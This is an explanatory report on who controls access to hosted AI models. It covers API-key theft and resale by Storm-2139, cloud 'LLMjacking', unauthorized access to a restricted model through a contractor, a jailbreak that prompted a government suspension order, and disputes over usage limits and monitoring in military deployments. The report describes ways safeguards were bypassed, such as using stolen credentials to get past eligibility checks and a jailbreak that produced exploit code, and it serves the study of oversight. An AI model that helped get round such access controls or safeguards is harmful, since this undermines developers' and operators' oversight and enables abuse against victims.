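A stolen key may also carry the victim's privileges. Microsoft allows some approved customers to loosen its content filters or stop it from storing their prompts for review. A thief with one of their keys would probably get the same settings, which may make these keys the most attractive to steal.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

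In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate content that its rules prohibit. It traced this to a group it calls Storm-2139, which had stolen keys to the Azure OpenAI Service (now part of Foundry) from several paying customers. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group used OpenAI's image model DALL-E to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Azure OpenAI was a "Limited Access" service, open only to customers who met Microsoft's eligibility criteria, but the stolen keys let the group use it without having to meet them.

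Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted it and supplied it at various prices, and users who made the images. Microsoft said there that members had collected keys exposed in public sources, but in the complaint, filed the same day, it said it did not know exactly how they had obtained all of the keys.

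Microsoft had first sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, under computer fraud, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws, among others. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. The filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

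In February Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against one of them for a similar reason, but kept the right to refile them. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police.

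After the seizure, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users and thefts from Azure that might run to millions. In another, dated 11 January 2025, the sender accused a man of currently using and selling Azure access. Microsoft published these emails without vouching for them, and the senders had reason to exaggerate other people's guilt.

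Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases with entries up to June 2026, reports that the group had its domains seized and lost its revenue. A civil court in Virginia can take away a website much more easily than it can reach a defendant in Iran. The list mentions no arrest or judgment in this case, though it mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two others.

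Microsoft found the theft because some users made content that broke its rules. Three other users, identified in the complaint only by number, had also gained access unlawfully but did not appear to have broken the content rules. If all the group's customers had wanted cheap help with homework, Microsoft's filters would have had little to flag, and the company might not have learned of the theft until a victim complained about a bill.

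OpenAI was less able to notice, since Microsoft ran the models and kept the prompts. Microsoft then stored every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, unless the customer had an exemption, so its software could check a stolen key's recent use. By May 2026, it was storing only some flagged traffic, so it would have less to search in a similar case.

Microsoft could also have made the keys less useful to steal. It advises customers with products in live use to replace keys with a login system tied to identities and roles, yet in the complaint it described keys as the default for most Azure services. Many customers will keep the default, especially small teams that set up their accounts quickly.

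### Theft of cloud model access in 2026

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) calls this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in its latest Threat Hunting Report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. In its main example, from May 2026, an intruder took over an identity in a company's cloud account and tried to use the platform's AI models. The platform refused at first. The intruder then gained administrator rights and, as SiliconANGLE reports, submitted the form on which customers must explain how they will use the models. The platform therefore received the intruder's answers under the victim's name and did not learn the customer's actual purpose.

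Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, adds that many seemed to come from the intruder's own customers, because they varied in length and went to several models in several regions. The intruder was apparently running a relay, like those in the previous section, on the victim's account. The platform's rate limits then slowed the traffic. CrowdStrike's report doesn't give the victim's final bill.

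Rate limits worked here because the intruder sent requests so quickly. At 50 a minute, the same 200,000 requests would have taken almost three days and might have looked like traffic from a busy new product. Pattern monitoring could still pick up signs such as the use of a model the account has never used before or activity at three in the morning, but a company that leaves its AI bill to the finance department may not look until the end of the month.

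That may be too late, because intruders can work quickly. Sysdig, a cloud security company, investigated an intruder who found valid credentials in public storage, gained administrator rights in the victim's AWS account within eight minutes and then used models in Bedrock.

It is harder to say how common these thefts are. CrowdStrike found that techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the AI-related attack techniques it observed over the year. Because that figure counts techniques, it doesn't measure what proportion of companies had access stolen or how much of any platform's traffic comes from thieves. The number of credentials that could be stolen is growing. Aviatrix, a security vendor, cites a study of more than 11,000 customer environments by another vendor, SentinelOne, in which the number of AI-related credentials rose by about 140% in a year. Most of those credentials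 may be safe, and both vendors sell products for protecting them.

### Sharing with the owner's consent

An account holder can also lend out access. This is harder to catch than theft in one respect, because the owner won't report it.

In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied software that turns the free access on AI companies' websites and apps into an API for other uses. They found 513 such projects on GitHub, 93% of them created in 2026, and traced 1,588 routes from them to 64 services. On 304 of the routes (19.1%), the software could choose or rotate between accounts, which let it pool the free allowances of several people or of one person's several accounts. One project they cite used the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle to answer programmers' questions, which required no account with the model's developer.

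Of the 62 services whose terms the team could examine, 48 restricted account sharing, but software that makes it easy to break this rule is also common. The study covers only free access and counts what the code can do, not how many people use it, so it can't show how often businesses share paid keys. The economics would be similar, though. A company that pays for more capacity than it needs could quietly sell the rest, and the cloud platform would see only a slight increase in business from a good customer.

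### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to keep a much more dangerous model within a small group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the restricted Mythos models already described. In testing, it had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and written working attacks that used them. Anthropic therefore withheld it from general release and started Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access for defensive work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, and says about 40 more organisations received access.

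Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documentation and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and the group also gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. That is good evidence that the group had access on the day of the demonstration. The claims about when the access began and how the group had used the model depend more on the source's word.

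Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that vendor's environment.

Accounts of how the group got in differ in emphasis. The Next Web attributed it mainly to a good guess about where the model was hosted. Bloomberg's source, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, also said that one person had access through their work for an Anthropic contractor. If that is right, the group already had a valid login and had to guess only the location of a model that the worker was presumably not supposed to use.

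The group avoided cyberattacks and gave Mythos harmless tasks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, so the access lasted at least 14 days. The reports from that week don't give an end date or any findings from Anthropic's investigation, or say whether anyone at Anthropic or the vendor had noticed the group before Bloomberg asked.

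### Who noticed, and how quickly

| Incident | First known sign | Who could stop it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Microsoft found prohibited content | Microsoft or the victims, by cancelling keys; a court, for the website | About five and a half months from discovery to public news of the seizure |
| Cloud account, May 2026 | A sudden flood of requests | The cloud platform or the victim | Rate limits slowed it after two minutes |
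| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A source told Bloomberg | Anthropic or its vendor | At least 14 days |

These times measure different things. Microsoft could cancel a key without a court order, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Malicious Copilot AI Use* reports that it revoked the group's access but gives no date. The alleged misuse happened in July and August 2024, according to ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services*, which suggests that Microsoft stopped at least that activity long before it went to court. Microsoft sued to take down the shop and identify the people running it. In the May case, the two minutes measure how long the platform took to slow the intruder, who may have kept some access afterwards.

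Detection was worst in the Mythos case, even though it involved the most closely guarded model. The group did not flood the service or ask for obviously forbidden material, so automated systems had less to detect. Its choice of harmless tasks should have been a clue, since Anthropic had opened the model to partners for security work, but someone would have had to be looking for unusually harmless use.

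### When partners and contractors hold the keys

Anthropic could choose the organisations in Project Glasswing, but each organisation decided which of its staff would use the model. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought thousands of people at these companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen.

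A rough calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose 50 organisations each let 40 people use the model, and each person independently has a 0.1% chance of losing or sharing access in a given month. The chance of at least one leak that month is about 86%. With 200 people instead of 2,000, it is about 18%. Even if every partner is careful, a leak can become likely when there are enough partners.

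The list of partners also left out some people who could reach the model. The person in Bloomberg's account worked for an Anthropic contractor, so the weak point seems to have been among Anthropic's own suppliers. Stricter vetting of partners such as Apple or JPMorganChase would have made no difference. A developer that restricts a model has to count everyone with access, including firms it hired for some other purpose.

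Misuse by a malicious intruder could be difficult to recognise because Glasswing's partners had permission to hunt for serious flaws in widely used software, which an attacker would also want to do. The developer therefore depends unusually heavily on knowing who is using the model, and a stolen or shared login hides that.

Lindner went further and said, without offering evidence, that China must already have breached the model if a random Discord group could get in. The group was not quite random, since its members included a contractor. But the more modest worry that a spy could gain access unnoticed is justified, because this group was found out after showing the model to a journalist, which a spy would not have done.

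Limited release still had advantages over publishing the model. The group could use Mythos but, as far as anyone has reported, did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. Defenders were also benefiting. On the day Bloomberg's story appeared, Mozilla said it had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. An attacker with the same 14 days could have compiled a list of similar flaws and kept it after the login was cancelled.

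## Who can switch a model or a customer off, and how quickly?

Who can revoke access to a hosted model depends on the delivery route and how many people would lose access. The table shows who is technically able to do so in each case.

| Who loses access | Developer's own API | Platform that a cloud company runs |
|---|---|---|
| One end user | The operator; also the developer, if the operator labels its users | The operator |
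| One operator | The developer | The cloud company |
| A region or class of people | The developer, as far as it knows who its customers are | The cloud company for its account holders, operators for their users |
| Every user of a model | The developer | The cloud company, often at the developer's request |

One company may be able to refuse a customer's requests when the customer has broken another company's rules. Operators enforce their own terms against end users. Google Cloud advises businesses that use Claude to log 30 days of requests so they can track misuse by their users. An employer can also block a model for its whole staff. When Microsoft-owned GitHub added Claude Fable 5 to its programming assistant Copilot, the model stayed off for business customers until an administrator turned it on (GitHub, 2026).

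To use Fable 5 on Google Cloud, a customer must accept both Anthropic's terms and a safety addendum from Google, according to Google Cloud. Google runs the servers for its version of the service, so Anthropic would need Google's help to cut that customer off. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic operates the service and could cut a customer off without Microsoft's help. Anthropic also provides the service-level agreement there, according to Virtualization Review (2026), so a customer that lost access would probably have to go to Anthropic, even if it paid through Microsoft.

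Regional limits depend on whose terms apply, so some Azure customers in China kept access to OpenAI's models after OpenAI blocked its own API there. Anthropic has more control over its most capable models, called Covered Models. AWS (2026) describes them as carrying extra access policies "wherever they're offered", although AWS still has to apply those policies in Bedrock.

Customers usually get long notice before a whole model is retired. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* puts the model's end date no earlier than 9 June 2027, with a legacy period of at least six months. But such dates cover only planned retirement. In June 2026, Bedrock's customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after its launch because of a government order.

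### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The events before the order are known mostly from unnamed sources. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Fable soon after its release on 9 June and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Two people familiar with Amazon gave this account. In its public statement, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the account, and said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

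Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports, also citing unnamed sources, that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. If so, fixing the jailbreak was not a realistic option, since Anthropic later needed more than two weeks to produce a fix and get the controls lifted.

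The order itself is much better established. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives its arrival time as 5:21 p.m., and The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued it. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, which also required government approval for any user abroad, so Americans outside the country would have lost access too. Lawyers dispute whether export-control law reaches this far, but the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied.

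### How the shutdown spread

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could stop its own API and Claude Platform on AWS directly, but it had to ask AWS to cut off access in Bedrock, where AWS (2026) had also launched Fable. At 9:26 p.m. AWS posted a notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions".

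The best evidence of when Anthropic's own API stopped serving Fable comes from Willison (2026), who had a script greet the model about once a minute. Fable replied at 9:57 p.m., and the next attempt, at 9:59, returned an error that recommended Opus 4.8. This was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, but the technical work may have taken much less time, because Anthropic was also talking to the administration after it learned of the controls. In Willison's log, Fable kept answering for more than an hour after the status page announced its suspension. AWS's notice doesn't give the minute when Bedrock stopped, but AWS posted it half an hour before Willison's access ended, so Bedrock probably didn't stop much later than Anthropic's API.

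Google and Microsoft left less of a public record. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable's launch on 9 June but not its removal, and the notes for July and early August don't mention its return. Anthropic later promised to re-enable the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry, which confirms that all three had lost it. Fable also disappeared from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, according to a consultant's account in HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026).

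Products further down the chain coped with varying success. GitHub suspended Fable throughout Copilot on 12 June and told users which Claude models still worked. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return. Netlify, a web-hosting company with a similar routing service, posted a notice at 4:25 a.m. on Saturday that requests were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). That was more than six hours after the model stopped responding on Anthropic's API.

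GitLab, which hosts software projects, recorded the problem as a fault in its own chat tool. People who selected Fable got an error and had to pick another model by hand, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). An operator can avoid this by programming its app to switch models automatically, but it should test the replacement's safeguards first.

Most Claude customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. But switching models did not turn off the prompt sharing that Bedrock customers had accepted to get Fable. InfoQ advised customers who had enabled sharing for a whole account to restore the stricter setting.

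### The terms of the return

Mythos 5 came back first, after the government approved access for a set of American organisations on 26 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working in Bedrock the same day, and GitHub announced its return to Copilot in a post reproduced by traeai (2026).

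The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

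Anthropic also trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's measurement, it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and it sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

None of these terms required Anthropic to separate Americans from everyone else. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concern about foreign nationals. Fable returned to users around the world, so the restriction seems to have ended without anyone finding a way to enforce it.

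### Why Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic chose one because the restriction took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Nationality is harder to check than location. An internet address can suggest that someone is in Ohio, but a German engineer there may share that address and a company account with an American colleague. A payment card shows where it was issued, but that doesn't prove the holder's citizenship. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses within hours and still broken the order by continuing to serve foreign nationals in the United States.

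Intermediaries make it harder to check users' nationality. If the hospital in the earlier example had used Fable, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each patient who asked about a tablet, but AWS and the software firm probably wouldn't have known it. The hospital would have had to ask patients for their passports or turn the chatbot off.

Some businesses could prepare for a similar order by setting up checks on users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. An employer could check its staff, but it would then have to give colleagues different tools depending on their nationality. A public app would have to collect identity documents from everyone, and users could still get around the check through relays.

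### Was a narrower response feasible?

Anthropic could cut off a single known customer. Some weeks before the order, officials asked it to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos because they suspected the company had links to China. A source close to Anthropic, quoted by Herrera and Nolan, said it did so quickly. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a similar source said Anthropic had acted without being threatened with export controls, but the White House said it had made that threat after learning of the access.

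The restriction on Mythos 5 could have been narrower from the start, because only a few trusted partners used the model. Anthropic could have suspended the foreign organisations and asked the American ones to keep foreign staff away from the model until the government approved them. The approval of 26 June followed roughly this pattern, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the approved organisations had to exclude foreign employees. That same week, after a government request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers. Starting with a short list is much easier than working out which existing users must lose access.

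Fable was available to the public, so no such list existed. Its users could have kept using it for most tasks if the government had restricted what the model could do instead of who could use it. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. It could perhaps have blocked most work on software flaws as well while it trained the new classifier. This would have annoyed programmers but hardly affected accountants or translators.

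Anthropic might have chosen this option earlier, but it could not after the order arrived, because the order applied to foreigners regardless of what they asked. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have been issued if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Another source, who was close to the company, denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. A voluntary pause would also have cut everyone off, though perhaps for a shorter time.

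The technique seems to have been less alarming than the response suggests. Anthropic describes it as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, the customers who fell back on Opus 4.8 could still do what Amazon had reported.

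Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and she also thought the government's response didn't match what the report said. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Officials still had some reason to use the larger switch. They had known about the jailbreak for roughly a day and could not rule out that it would unlock something worse. Anthropic had itself called the underlying model too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually. These reasons would justify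 a pause of a few days while experts compared Fable with other models, but they only weakly justify keeping the public model off for nearly three weeks, especially if other models on sale could do the same thing.

### Amazon's part

Amazon hosted and resold Fable through Bedrock, and it was also the source of the warning. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

These roles can make Amazon a useful independent check. A large cloud company has skilled security staff, and its own customers would suffer if a model helped attackers. Amazon also deserves some credit for reporting a fault in a product it profits from. It stood to lose money from the warning, since it could no longer sell Fable and the order threatened the value of its investment. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before Jassy spoke to officials, and Jassy told Bessent that he was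 worried about every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

The same facts also point to a possible conflict of interest. Amazon can privately raise concerns about a supplier with people who can shut down that supplier's product, and it sells rival models to the customers who need a replacement. A Bedrock customer who lost Fable could switch to one of OpenAI's models without leaving Amazon, so Amazon probably lost less from the shutdown than Anthropic did. Anthropic also depends on Amazon, which makes it awkward for Anthropic to complain.

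Nobody has produced evidence that Amazon wanted the models removed, and it is unclear whether the tests were its own idea. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had acted on a government request, but cited an unnamed source in Politico who said officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If they had, Jassy's call looks more like a response to that request than an accusation. The known facts fit an independent check better than a commercial attack, but outsiders can't tell which it was while the report and the conversations remain private.

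A public system for rating jailbreaks would make Amazon's motives matter less. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on added capability. It might score high on ease of use, because it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code. With these scores, officials could have seen that the jailbreak was easy to use but added little to what attackers could already do. Some conflict of interest would remain, because the companies drafting the system also sell the models whose jailbreaks it would rate.

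## What control remains when the customer is a government?

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. The government was also running Claude on its own national security systems, where Anthropic could not have withdrawn anything.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. It used them through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including the data company Palantir. Palantir's Maven Smart System used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

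The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department, gives the fullest public description of this route. Anthropic hands the model to the department or a contractor. The department and outside cloud companies test it, and the department decides whether to deploy it. From then on, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it must train a new model, which goes through the same tests. The government did not dispute any of this.

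Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score instead of the real-time classifiers on commercial versions of Claude. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The department's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst had asked Claude to search Americans' phone records and the model had complied, Anthropic would not have known.

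### OpenAI's military ban and Microsoft's terms

The Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft while OpenAI's usage policy still banned "military and warfare" applications. Microsoft began offering the models to American government agencies through Azure in June 2023, and Bloomberg reported at the time that a Defense Department research office planned to experiment with them. OpenAI lifted the ban in January 2024. In March 2026 Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the department had experimented with Microsoft's version while the ban was in force.

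Microsoft told The Intercept in 2024 that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool under a Microsoft contract. On that reading, nobody broke a rule, because OpenAI's ban applied only to its direct customers and the Pentagon was Microsoft's customer. OpenAI could not have checked for itself how the Pentagon used the models, because Microsoft doesn't pass it the prompts. Little is known about what the Pentagon did with them, and a trial in a research office may have been harmless.

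Anthropic's policy, by contrast, still applies when cloud platforms or contractors deliver Claude. The department therefore could not avoid Anthropic's limits by buying through Palantir, and it set out to remove them.

### The quarrel over two limits

In autumn 2025 the US defence department and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use.

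By then, the American military's capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January had made the negotiations harder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. The department later cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor as a reason to distrust the company. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use. The record doesn't show whether the executive who asked the questions was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job.

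Anthropic could not see the traffic, so asking the contractor was one of the few ways it could learn how the military was using Claude. The department treated the question as a warning that Anthropic might disable its software.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the lawful-use term. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. As the court later noted, these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

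Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department's formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

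### The arguments for and against a supplier's limits

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) supports all lawful national security uses apart from the two exceptions. In emails to the department, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he thought AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law "was not written to address", so a use could be lawful and still be mass surveillance. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

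The department answered that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's executives had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

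The department is surely right that an officer under missile attack can't wait for a company in San Francisco to answer the phone. The objection is weaker against a fixed rule that everyone knows in advance, because the military can plan to use another tool for the forbidden task. Anthropic's position also has a problem, because it would have a private company, whose executives voters can't remove, set limits on surveillance that Congress has not set. But the department could have dealt with that by buying from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

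Michael also made a technical argument in a declaration of 17 March, saying that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, the department stopped relying on this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged version in future.

### Two courts and two definitions

The department had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts.

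The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system or maliciously add unwanted functions to it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that openly insisting on contract terms was nothing like sabotage. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and officials' later discussions about working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

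The other case concerned a 2018 law, which Congress assigned to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September, that court ruled for the department by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but the majority held that a good motive was no defence. Nor did they think Anthropic's lack of a remote kill switch settled the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using models "trapped in amber". The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

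Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering only deceptive and subversive conduct, because it lists "manipulate" alongside acts such as sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but the designation it upheld is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.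 United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take up the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department has replaced Claude. In March it gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which set a deadline around the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was still moving classified work on 11 September. By 5 October it had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report that 정 summarises, and the delay arose because Claude was built into so many systems. Anthropic could not shut off these copies of Claude itself, and the department, which could, took about seven months to do so.

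### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract, which permits "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI says it uses other means to keep limits on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates and can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

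The department might be able to narrow the contract's ban on directing autonomous weapons by changing its own policy. The contract says the department may not use the system to direct such weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published text gives a date for one directive on autonomous weapons, but the phrase about department policy has no date, so a government lawyer could read it as including later policies.

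On 2 March OpenAI added a clause against the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which also covers personal data that the government buys. The department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. Because the clause is limited to intentional surveillance, it would not obviously cover one of Anthropic's worries, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

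OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only service can't power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the device itself. The lack of an on-device model is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its connection. But a drone that stays connected could in principle send pictures to the cloud and act on the answer, so preventing this use would still depend partly on the safeguards and the contract.

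Google followed in April but has not published its contract. The known terms come mainly from The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The deal allows use for "any lawful government purpose". It says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Tom's Hardware reports that Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a clause denying Google "any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. More than 560 Google employees had just urged the company to refuse such a deal. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called its limits "aspirational language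 with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

| | Anthropic, Claude Gov before the dispute | OpenAI, 2026 | Google, 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | National security work, apart from two main bans | All lawful purposes, with some limits | Any lawful government purpose |
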